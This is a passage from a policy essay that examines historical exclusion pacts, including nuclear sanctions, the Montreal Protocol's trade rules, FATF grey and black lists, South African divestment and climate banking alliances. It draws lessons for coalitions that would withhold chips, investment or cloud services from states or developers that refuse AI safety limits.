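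Miller considers this part of a pattern. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programs that year, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader. Then the United States left the Iran deal. If a government expects punishment whether or not it gives up its program, threats give it no reason to stop. North Korea's leaders could reasonably conclude that keeping their weapons was safer.

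### Support inside the target country

Sanctions are often supposed to turn people against the policy that provoked them, but they can also rally people around their government, as Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe. Two studies tested this directly, although neither was about nuclear weapons.

Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018) studied how Israelis reacted when the European Union decided in 2015 that goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank must carry special labels. Even this mild measure increased support for hardline policies and hostility toward Europe. They also ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents were likely to favor concessions only under the most extreme condition, a comprehensive boycott by a country they considered a key ally. Like Miller's findings, this suggests that pressure works best when it comes from a country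 the target depends on.

Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi used a trade model to estimate how much trade each Russian region had lost to the 2014 sanctions. They then compared how voting changed from before the sanctions to after them in regions that had lost more trade and regions that had lost less. In the average district, exposure to the sanctions increased the vote share of President Putin and his party by about 13%, with most of the gain coming from the Communists.

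Putin's vote rose more in regions where trade had fallen more, which the nationwide jump in his popularity after Russia seized Crimea can't explain. But Russian elections are not free, and officials in struggling regions may have tried harder to produce a good result for him.

### Third countries and the size of the coalition

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early separates countries that help a sanctioned state for political reasons from those that trade with it for profit. Researchers call the first kind black knights, and the Soviet Union was one when it supported Cuba. The second kind includes many allies of the sanctioning state, which have little fear that their protector will punish them for the trade. Merchants in Dubai traded heavily with Iran despite the United Arab Emirates' close ties with the United States.

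Backfilling can happen quickly. China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues cite. They got it more cheaply because European buyers had left. China has also bought most of Iran's oil exports in recent years. Before the UN sanctions returned, this was backfilling rather than defection, because China had never agreed to the American sanctions.

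A sanctioning state can punish outsiders who do business with its target. The French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States $8.9 billion in penalties for handling payments for sanctioned countries. Felbermayr and colleagues report that American sanctions hurt Cuba more by reducing its trade with third countries than by cutting its trade with the United States. Punishing outsiders works only if they can't do without the sanctioning state's market or currency. The target may still build closer ties elsewhere, as Russia did with China, India and Turkey.

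Statistical studies had found that sanctions succeeded less often when more countries cooperated, even though a bigger coalition leaves fewer outsiders. Drezner investigated why in a 2000 article and concluded that the main problem was enforcement. Members agreed to sanctions and then gradually resumed trading with the target, often under pressure from their own businesses. Coalitions backed by an international organization held up better because it helped governments resist that pressure.

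Another possible reason is that governments recruit large coalitions for their hardest cases. However, Bapat and Morgan (2009) used a newer dataset and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. Bapat and colleagues (2013) tested many possible causes of success across many statistical models and found that the involvement of an international institution was one of the few that held up consistently. The two bodies of research disagree about the effect of coalition size but agree that an institution helps. Such an institution has a role much like the Hansa's, although few international organizations can threaten their members with anything as costly as expulsion from the Hansa.

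### What carries over to states that refuse AI limits

A threat to withhold chips, cloud computing and advanced models would probably deter states that can't get them anywhere else, which includes most countries today. It would do much less to deter a state that makes its own chips, as China does. Nuclear history suggests that members should make the threat before a state has built its own program, and write it into law so that they can't easily make exceptions for useful allies.

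A state can also become less dependent on others once it is excluded. Trade sanctions led Iran to increase production in some agricultural sectors by as much as 30%, according to Felbermayr and colleagues. Building an advanced chip industry is far harder than increasing farm output, but a state that expects a long embargo has a strong reason to try.

Nuclear sanctions also had the advantage that both superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, and an AI coalition might lack such agreement. In Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, Andrew Coe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union took this position because if either armed its friends, the other would arm its own. If only one AI superpower refuses to supply reckless states, they can turn to the other. For both to refuse, each would have to believe that it gains more from joint restraint than from winning customers.

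A very large AI data center is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. But satellites can't show whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers, and once the model is trained, copies fit on a few storage devices. Members of an AI pact would therefore need inspectors inside, or reliable records of chips and their use. Iran restricted inspections when it stopped getting anything in return, and a state under a permanent AI embargo would have little reason to allow them.

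The draft superintelligence treaty offers excluded states a way back in, but Amodei's plan doesn't offer China one in return for safety commitments. States also have to believe the offer will be kept. Iran's relief from American sanctions lasted a little over two years, so any government negotiating over AI could expect the next American president to cancel its deal too.

A coalition could reduce this risk by releasing chips in installments as inspectors confirm that the state is complying with the limits. Neither side would then have to trust the other for long. But chips keep working after delivery, so each shipment would make the state a little less dependent on the next one.

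## Closing markets to non-members: the Montreal Protocol and the money-laundering blacklist

The Security Council aimed its nuclear sanctions at particular governments. Other exclusion pacts apply to any state that stays outside a treaty or falls below a standard, and people often credit two of these with success. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every UN member state has joined it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, and many of them have changed their laws to get off the lists.

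### The trade rules of the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the 1980s, refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics factories used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which drift upward and destroy ozone. Each country was tempted to free-ride on other countries' CFC cuts, and factories could move to countries that didn't limit CFCs.

The protocol limits how much of these chemicals its members make and use. Its rules on trade with non-members, which appear in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), took effect in steps:

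1. From 1990, members could not import CFCs, or the related chemicals in fire extinguishers, from non-members.
2. From 1993, they could not export them to non-members either. The 1987 wording, which UNEP also publishes, had put this ban only on developing countries.
3. Members drew up a list of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and agreed to stop importing those from non-members. A member that objected to the list didn't have to apply it.
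4. They considered a similar ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible.
5. Members must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and may not newly subsidize them. Equipment that recycles, destroys or replaces the chemicals is exempt.

A non-member can escape the trade bans without joining if it submits data and a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the limits. Conversely, a member that hasn't accepted the limits on a newer chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical. Trade therefore depends on conduct, so a government that dislikes the treaty for political reasons can still trade by complying. Taiwan couldn't join because most governments don't recognize it as a state, but it phased out CFCs on the treaty's timetable.

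Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the members also created a fund, financed by the industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million in reserve for when China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### The tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made joining each government's best choice once enough others had joined. An outsider could trade freely only with other outsiders, so each new member increased the trade a country lost by staying out.

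Suppose there are ten equal countries. A country that gives up the chemicals loses 5, and every country, itself included, gains 1. If all ten give them up, each is 5 better off overall, but a country that does it alone is 4 worse off. Now suppose members of a pact to give up the chemicals refuse to trade with non-members, and each country loses 1 for every country it can't trade with. The table leaves out the benefit from other countries' cuts, which a country receives whether or not it joins.

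| Other countries already in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Stay out |
| 3 | 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 | Stay out |
| 6 | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Stay out |
| 7 | 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Join |
| 9 | 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Join |

The tipping point is seven members, after which each of the other three countries does better by joining. A treaty with only six members would collapse, because each member, with five partners, would lose 8 by staying but only 5 by leaving.

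No country wants to be the first to join such a treaty. The usual solution is a clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. If this treaty required eight members, a country that ratified early would have no obligations under it until the eighth joined. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

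Each member also loses less by carrying out the threat as the treaty grows. With nine countries inside, the last outsider loses 9, while each member loses only 1 by refusing to trade with it. In practice, members had another reason to keep the bans, since open trade would have let production move to the outsiders.

### Lost trade or cheap substitutes

The countries that started the treaty probably didn't need a threat. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it almost $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

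Switching also turned out to be easier than industry had feared. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It and its competitors could sell the replacements, often at higher prices. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning.

In the ten-country example, a substitute that cut the cost of switching from 5 to 1 would lower the tipping point from seven to five. A payment of 4 from a fund would have the same effect. If switching cost less than 1, a country would switch without any trade ban. The substitutes, the fund and the trade bans all arrived within a few years of 1990, so the rush to join in those years doesn't show which mattered most.

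Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, addressed part of this problem by modeling when each government ratified. In the model, membership becomes more attractive over time whatever other governments do. Other countries' ratifications can also lead a government to ratify sooner, as in Barrett's account, or later, because it can benefit from their cuts without making its own. Wagner used the ratification dates to estimate the direction and strength of this influence, and simulations to explore what could produce it. But even strong evidence that governments followed each other wouldn't show that the trade threat was the reason, because each new member also enlarged the market for substitutes, which would have made them cheaper for the next country.

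The histories of individual countries give limited evidence of whether the trade threat worked. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade rules, and Taiwan's compliance is hard to explain without them. China and India refused to join until the industrial countries agreed to pay. The threat therefore probably mattered most for exporters that joined late, and much less for the founders. Members hardly ever had to enforce the bans against a determined holdout, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary.

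### The grey list and the black list

The G7 governments created the FATF in 1989. Its standards require countries to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and to make banks identify their customers. A team of experts from other countries and international organizations evaluates each country about every ten years.

Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan for fixing them. Monaco, for example, went on the list in June 2024, and by October 2026 the FATF had found that it had substantially completed its plan (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). On October 30 the FATF took Monaco off the list, together with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and warned Vietnam about its slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

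The much shorter black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures, such as limiting financial dealings, against Iran and North Korea. It asks only for extra checks for Burma.

Only those countermeasures resemble an exclusion pact. The FATF doesn't ask anyone to refuse dealings with a grey-listed country, and any refusal comes from private banks. Suppose a New York bank earns $50,000 a year handling dollar payments for a small bank abroad. The small bank's country is then grey-listed, and the New York bank decides it needs extra checks costing $70,000. It could skip them, but its regulator might fine it heavily if criminals used the account. The cheapest option is to close the account, which bankers call de-risking.

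De-risking needs no agreement, so it avoids the problem that the German merchants had in Bruges. The New York bank has a selfish reason to close the account whether or not other banks do, and nobody has to catch defectors. But governments can't easily control how far the banks go. When Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined the grey list, the US Treasury's financial crimes office warned against "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking", according to Global Relay's *FinCEN tells firms to revisit jurisdictional risk*. Britain has gone further by changing its rules. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since June 30, 2026, a listing automatically requires British firms to make extra checks only if the country is on the black list. Firms must still make them wherever they judge the risk to be high.

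### What listing costs a country

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks moved resources away from listed countries and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that this research found a drop of about 16% in cross-border bank liabilities. It also cites an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), which estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

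Two political scientists later reran Morse's analysis of the banks. The original calculation had covered only ten countries because of missing data. A simpler one covering 135 countries found a drop of less than 3%, which could have been due to chance. They also found no reliable effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid. Compliance experts explained to them that banks consult dozens of lists and buy detailed profiles of individual customers, so a list of countries adds little.

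The newest estimate lies between these. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a GDP of $40 billion a year, that is $130 million to $260 million less each quarter. Outflows changed less. The drop in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

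Lagarda and Verastegui also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a sudden drop of about the same size, which a slow economic decline couldn't easily produce. They argue that earlier studies missed part of the effect because banks begin to pull back during the evaluation, so the change at listing looks smaller. Listing therefore probably does cost vulnerable countries money, though much less than the most alarming estimates.

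After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back. Banks that have closed an account have to pay to set up the relationship again, and many apparently don't. This lasting penalty is a good deterrent for countries that aren't yet on the list, but it reduces the reward for compliance for those already on it.

Governments may also overestimate the penalty. One official told a researcher that the prospect of blacklisting focused policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". If banks react as little as the reanalysis of Morse's work suggests, many countries have changed their laws for fear of a loss they would hardly have noticed, and the threat works as long as governments believe in it.

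### Laws without enforcement

Passing a law is the easiest way to satisfy an evaluator. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Enforcement was much worse. About half of the countries evaluated had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in repeated rounds of costly, superficial compliance.

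Researchers have also tested banks by posing as customers who showed signs of money laundering. Many banks offered to serve them, and mentioning the FATF made no significant difference. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the least compliant. In its current round of evaluations, the FATF gives more weight to whether laws work in practice.

The FATF's strongest members are the hardest to discipline. In August 2026 the United States permanently exempted American companies from a rule requiring them to report their real owners to the Treasury, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The FATF's 2026 evaluation then gave the country a "Low" rating for ownership transparency, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026). As a result, the United States must report back to the FATF more often, a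 process called enhanced follow-up. Banks have little reason to avoid the United States over this, since few of them could do without dollars. The FATF has treated Russia, another powerful country, somewhat less leniently. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put it on the black list.

Clear conditions don't always produce compliance either. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* tells Iran to complete its action plan and says that countermeasures might be suspended if Iran ratifies and implements two treaties, on organized crime and terrorist financing. It also asks Iran to stop exempting certain armed groups from its law against financing terrorism. Iran supports some of those groups as part of its foreign policy, and American sanctions would still keep most banks away even if Iran complied.

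### What an AI coalition could bar

Amodei's coalition would offer its members chips, and the certification plan by Trager and colleagues would close markets to uncertified states. Either could have a tipping point like the one in the ten-country example. Like the ozone fund, chips would make joining more attractive. But if a coalition fell short of the tipping point, its trade threat would help little, and a coalition without China and its closest trading partners could easily fall short.

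Advanced chips are the closest match to CFCs among the things such a coalition could bar. They are physical goods from a few manufacturers, and customs officers can demand a license for each shipment, as they do for ozone-depleting chemicals (WTO, *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*). An AI service that a foreign company sells under its own name is also fairly visible. Trager and colleagues' supply-chain import ban would be harder to enforce, because a car whose engineers used an uncertified country's AI looks like any other car. The ozone treaty's members faced the same problem with circuit boards made using CFCs and gave up on banning them.

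Members of the Montreal Protocol could also detect cheating by measuring the air. After 2012, monitoring stations detected an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings were published and China cracked down. Training a banned AI model, by contrast, releases nothing that a distant station could measure.

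Whether AI has a cheap, safe substitute depends on what the coalition demands. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas. Similarly, if the coalition demands testing and better security, a developer can still sell a model that does nearly everything an untested one would, at a somewhat higher price. The draft superintelligence treaty would go further and cap the training of the most capable models. Those models are valuable because they would do what permitted ones can't, so they have no close substitute. In the ten-country example, if a country lost 9 instead of 5 by giving up the technology, it would join only after all nine others had, so one holdout would make the rest leave.

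Some rules make it easier than others to write a workable test for getting off the list. Compliance with the ozone treaty is measured in tons of chemicals, and compliance with an AI treaty could similarly be measured in chips or training computation. A requirement for "adequate oversight of AI" would be harder to test, and is closer to what the FATF evaluates. A government could pass an AI safety law and set up an agency to enforce it, but give the agency only six employees. Evaluators would have to check whether the agency had ever delayed a release or found a fault the developer had missed, and be as willing to fail the United States as any other country.

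An AI coalition could also copy the ozone treaty's exception for non-members that comply with its rules. Amodei's plan has no such exception. With one, China could buy chips if it accepted inspections and the same limits on training as members.

The FATF's indirect method would be harder to apply to AI. Banks avoid listed countries partly because their own regulators can fine them. A hospital that buys an AI service from a country on a list of reckless states faces no similar risk, so it has little reason to look for another supplier unless the law makes it liable for any resulting harm.

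## Investors who refuse to finance: apartheid South Africa and the climate alliances

Some investors refuse to finance a company or government because they object to what it does, whereas banks that close accounts in grey-listed countries are mostly protecting themselves from fines. Campaigners have called for investors to refuse to finance apartheid South Africa and the oil industry, and some responsible investors now want the same for AI developers.

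### How selling shares is supposed to hurt a company

A company gets money when it sells new shares. When one investor later sells those shares to another, the company neither receives nor loses money. Divestment is usually this second kind of sale, so it can only work indirectly. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, and buyers get a bigger claim on future profits for each dollar they pay. The company then has to offer equally good terms on any new shares, which raises its cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require. A factory that would earn 8.5% a year is worth building if investors require 8%, but not if they require 9%.

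*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates that divestment at its current level changes the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company that raised $1 billion would have to earn an extra $44,000 a year, which is too little to stop it from building a factory.

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100, of which $25 is in polluting companies. Socially conscious investors own $2 of the total, close to Berk and van Binsbergen's figure for the United States. They exchange their 50 cents of polluting shares for clean ones. Everyone else, with $98, now has to hold the whole $25, so polluting shares rise from 25% of their portfolios to 25.5%. They will want only a tiny discount for this, because the two kinds mostly rise and fall together and a pension fund can hold one in place of the other.

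Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that more than 80% of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect. In the example, the remaining investors would have less than $20 to hold $25 of shares, so unless those investors borrowed, prices would have to fall a long way. The current effect is only 8 basis points even if a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors is right, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. Berk and van Binsbergen also found little effect on share prices when companies joined or left the index followed by the world's largest social index fund.

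Other researchers have found that climate-minded investors do raise polluters' costs, so the size of the effect is still disputed. The calculation also assumes that there are many other buyers. A borrower that depends on a few lenders is much more exposed when they refuse to lend, as South Africa was in 1985.

### Two refusals in South Africa

The share boycott was the more visible refusal. By the end of 1988, 23 American states, 19 counties and 79 cities had taken economic measures against South Africa, according to Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*. California announced it would gradually sell $11 billion of holdings in companies with ties to the country.

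Teoh, Welch and Wazzan studied how markets reacted to announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and corporate withdrawals in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999). They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attribute this to these companies doing very little of their business there. They also found weak evidence that institutions increased their holdings in companies that withdrew.

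This doesn't prove that the campaign failed. Companies with little at stake in South Africa could easily leave to avoid trouble at home, and many did. Of the 350 to 400 American companies with direct investments there in January 1984, 136 remained by mid-1988. But these departures needn't have hurt South Africa much if someone else bought and ran the businesses.

The banks did far more damage. *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis* (Hirsch, 1989) describes how South Africa came to owe foreigners about $24 billion, more than 70% of it due within a year. It could manage this debt only while lenders kept renewing their loans. On July 31, 1985, eleven days after the government declared a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan announced that it would stop renewing its loans. Another American bank followed the next day, and more did so during August. British banks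 began to hold back, and German and Swiss banks wouldn't fill the gap. By the end of August, the currency had reached a record low and the government had closed the stock and currency markets. It then suspended repayment of $10 billion.

The banks had no known agreement to refuse, so this wasn't an exclusion pact, but they didn't need an agreement. Suppose a country owes ten banks $1 billion each, all due this month, and has $3 billion in cash. If eight banks renew their loans, it can easily repay the other two. If four demand repayment, it can't repay them all, so a bank that expects three others to demand repayment wants to do so first. Each refusal therefore makes other lenders who fear a default more likely to refuse, whereas in an ordinary embargo each refusal makes it more profitable for somebody else to deal with the target.

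Hirsch thinks fear of losing money was the banks' main motive, but politics helps explain why the American banks moved first. Campaigners had been pressing them for years to cut their ties with South Africa. The banks had responded partly by switching to short-term interbank loans, which they didn't have to disclose and could end quickly. About 85% of American loans to South Africa were short-term, compared with 31% of German ones.

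Archbishop Desmond Tutu and other church leaders asked the banks not to reschedule the debt until the government made fundamental political reforms. The banks never specified which reforms they wanted, only that the reforms had to satisfy Western public opinion and reduce pressure from lobby groups. In January 1986 the government promised several reforms, and it lifted the state of emergency shortly before the last part of the negotiations in March. Soon after the negotiations ended, it imposed a broader state of emergency.

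The next agreement, in 1987, came with no apparent political demands and required South Africa to repay only $1.5 billion of the frozen loans over three years. In 1989 campaigners tried to stop American banks from rescheduling again and failed, according to South African History Online's *4 October 1989*. By then the banks' money was stuck, and they were more likely to be repaid if South Africa's economy survived. South Africa had already exploited this dependence in 1986, when it threatened to stop repaying if Western governments imposed sanctions, but the US Congress imposed them anyway.

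Small European banks also discreetly arranged new loans for South Africa, and most of the banks that had stopped lending still financed its trade. A South African official said that a real exclusion from trade finance would "put us on a barter system overnight". Some of these deals depended on secrecy. When leaked documents showed that Canada's Toronto Dominion Bank was offering credit to two South African banks at higher rates than before, political pressure forced it to cut its ties.

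Coulibaly calculates that between 1985 and 1993, investment in South Africa averaged 25.6% less, and output per worker 9.5% less, than if they had kept growing at their earlier rates. Trade sanctions and political unrest account for some of this, and Coulibaly acknowledges that their effects are hard to separate from those of the loss of finance. The political effect is even less certain. Hirsch, writing before apartheid ended, argued that economic weakness was pushing the government toward reform. Levy, in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concludes that sanctions probably played a very small role, because their economic impact was limited and the political change came years later, and gives more weight to other causes, including the collapse of the communist bloc. The refusal of credit made South Africa poorer and won some short-lived concessions, but it is uncertain whether it brought down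 apartheid.

### When expensive money makes polluters dirtier

If a refusal does raise a company's cost of capital, the company may behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that this happens with polluters because cleaner production usually costs more at first and pays off later.

In their model, a project that pays *C* next year, with payments growing at a rate *g* each year after that, is worth *C*/(*r* − *g*), where *r* is the cost of capital. Suppose a dirty project pays $8 million every year without growth, and a clean one pays $4 million next year and grows by 4% a year. If investors require an 8% return, each project is worth $100 million. If they require 10%, the dirty project is worth $80 million and the clean one about $67 million, so a company that was indifferent between them now chooses the dirty one.

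In their 2024 draft, Hartzmark and Shue tested this with emissions data from 2002 to 2020. They compared the fifth of companies with the highest emissions per dollar of revenue (the "dirty" companies) with the fifth that had the lowest (the "clean" ones). When a dirty company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tons per $1 million of revenue. After severe financial trouble, such as difficulty paying interest, its emissions rose by roughly 40 to 75 tons per $1 million. Emissions at the clean companies, mostly in fields such as insurance and health care, changed very little.

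Bad management could cause both financial trouble and pollution. Hartzmark and Shue therefore repeated the test with the average cost of capital in each company's industry, leaving out the company itself, and got a similar result. They also looked at periods when investors favored dividends, which makes capital cheaper for companies that pay large ones. In those years, dirty companies with high dividends cut their emissions by 43 more tons per $1 million than other dirty companies did.

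Clean companies emit about 5 tons per $1 million of revenue, and dirty ones emit 261 times as much, or roughly 1,300 tons. The extra 6.2 tons is an increase of about 0.5% for a dirty company, and even severe financial trouble adds only 3% to 6%. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that divestment has raised the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, divestment would add about 0.03 tons. At today's level, it is probably too weak to make polluters cleaner or dirtier.

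These companies were also short of money for reasons other than investors' objections to their emissions. The prospect of cheaper capital could give a company a reason to clean up, and this could outweigh the effect Hartzmark and Shue describe. But they find that sustainable funds have given polluters little such incentive. The funds reward percentage cuts, so a clean company that eliminates all 5 tons of its emissions looks far better than a dirty one that cuts 1%, even though that 1% is 13 tons. The funds also hold few shares in dirty companies, even those that have cut their emissions a lot. An exclusion pact that worked this way would continue to exclude a target after it complied.

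Hartzmark and Shue measure pollution per dollar of revenue, but a company that loses enough financing will eventually shrink, and its total emissions will fall. Exclusion can therefore contain a company while worsening its conduct, a kind of radicalization that a shortage of cash can cause even without resentment.

### Leaving or voting

Shareholders who object to a company can also keep their shares and vote instead of selling. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model. If a tenth of investors sell their shares in dirty companies, fewer than a tenth of those companies become clean, because selfish investors buy more of the shares. Voting works better if most shareholders care at least a little about other people. If most are purely selfish, selling works better, though neither approach generally produces the best outcome.

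An advantage of voting is that each shareholder bears little of the cost. Suppose a cleaner process would cost a company $50 million and prevent $100 million of harm to others. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $50 if it adopted the process, and might well vote for it. Shareholders who sell in protest give up that vote, probably to someone who cares less about the harm.

A small shareholder can also win a vote by persuading larger ones. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of the company's shares, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board because much larger funds voted for its candidates. But this approach works only at companies whose shareholders can outvote the managers.

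### How the bank alliance fell apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with UN backing, was the largest recent attempt to coordinate lenders. At its peak it had nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members promised to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. The alliance collapsed even though it required less of its members than an exclusion pact would, since they set their own targets and didn't have to refuse any particular oil company.

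Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five largest American banks followed by early January. Canada's big banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks began leaving in March. The alliance loosened its climate requirements in April, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in July and August. The remaining members voted to close it on October 3, 2025.

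Banks had begun leaving because they feared antitrust suits, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had accused members of breaching antitrust rules. The threat of a suit became more credible in November 2024, when Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. The states had also started excluding financial companies themselves. A 2021 Texas law, for example, requires state funds to sell their shares in financial firms that boycott the oil and gas industry.

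Membership exposed a bank to lawsuits and lost business, while leaving brought little more than some criticism. A bank could also leave and keep its climate policy. Of the six largest American banks, only Wells Fargo had dropped its own net-zero goal when the environmental group Sierra Club wrote *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The other five may have left mainly to escape the legal risk of acting together. But keeping their targets may not have lost them much business, since the Sierra Club considered those targets inadequate and complained that banks were still financing new fossil fuel projects.

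Each departure also made the next one easier, because later ones drew fewer headlines and the banks that stayed became easier for hostile politicians to single out. A similar chain reaction in 1985 had led lenders to refuse South Africa credit. This time it ended a much milder form of refusal, because banks now faced danger for belonging to the group.

Much the same happened to the asset managers' net-zero group, which suspended its work in January 2025, soon after BlackRock left. When it relaunched its commitments that October, it no longer asked members to aim for net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

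### Who would have to refuse an AI developer

Google and Meta can finance much of their AI work from advertising profits, so investors have little to withhold from them. But OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous amounts of outside money. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI. The same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a round led by GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue.

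Many of these backers would lose by refusing. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing and chips to the developers they finance, so some of their money comes back as sales. Existing shareholders that withheld money from the next round would also reduce the value of their own stakes, much as South Africa's creditors would have lost by letting it go bankrupt. If American investors did refuse, sovereign wealth funds could provide the money instead.

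No investor group appears to have made its money conditional on safety commitments. New York City's request that Anthropic delay its share sale came from one investor. A larger group would have more influence over such a sale than over later trading, because the company receives the money from new shares. But suppose Anthropic sold 4% of its shares at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, to raise $60 billion. If investors who would have bought a tenth of those shares refused, Anthropic would have to raise $6 billion from other investors. Even if that meant cutting the price by 5%, it could still raise $60 billion by selling 4.2% of its shares.

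Pension funds would have a better antitrust defense than rival labs, but the banks left their climate alliance without waiting for a court to rule against it. Funds that agreed not to finance a popular AI company might abandon the pact just as quickly if politicians accused them of sabotaging American technology.

A refusal could do more damage to a developer that loses money and needs new financing every year. Like South Africa in 1985, it could run short if one prominent backer pulled out and others followed out of fear. But the run would end when investors stopped fearing losses, whether or not the developer had become safer. A developer short of cash might also favor whatever brings in money soonest, as polluters do. Releasing a model brings in revenue at once, while months of safety testing delay it. This is only an analogy, since Hartzmark and Shue studied emissions, but it is a good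 reason to attach a clear safety condition to any refusal.

Voting is a poor alternative at several of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders together control most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints its board, and Anthropic created a trust to choose most of its directors. An investor therefore has the most influence before buying. The lead investor in a private round could insist on outside audits in the contract. This wouldn't require a pact, but a developer with other offers could turn the money down.

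## Internet companies refusing service: Parler and Kiwi Farms

A cloud company can hurt a customer much faster than an investor can, because the service stops as soon as the company closes the account. Internet companies cut off the social network Parler in 2021 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. They had no known agreement, so these weren't strictly exclusion pacts. But several companies refused the same target within weeks, and these cases are the closest precedents for cloud companies refusing a reckless AI developer.

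### How Parler went offline and came back

Parler moderated posts more lightly than Twitter and benefited from Twitter's attempts to enforce its own rules. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021) describes how Parler launched a "Twexit" campaign after Twitter began flagging President Trump's posts in 2020. By January 2021, Parler had about 2.3 million daily users and a reputation as a home for conspiracy theorists and the far right. Three companies stopped serving it after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

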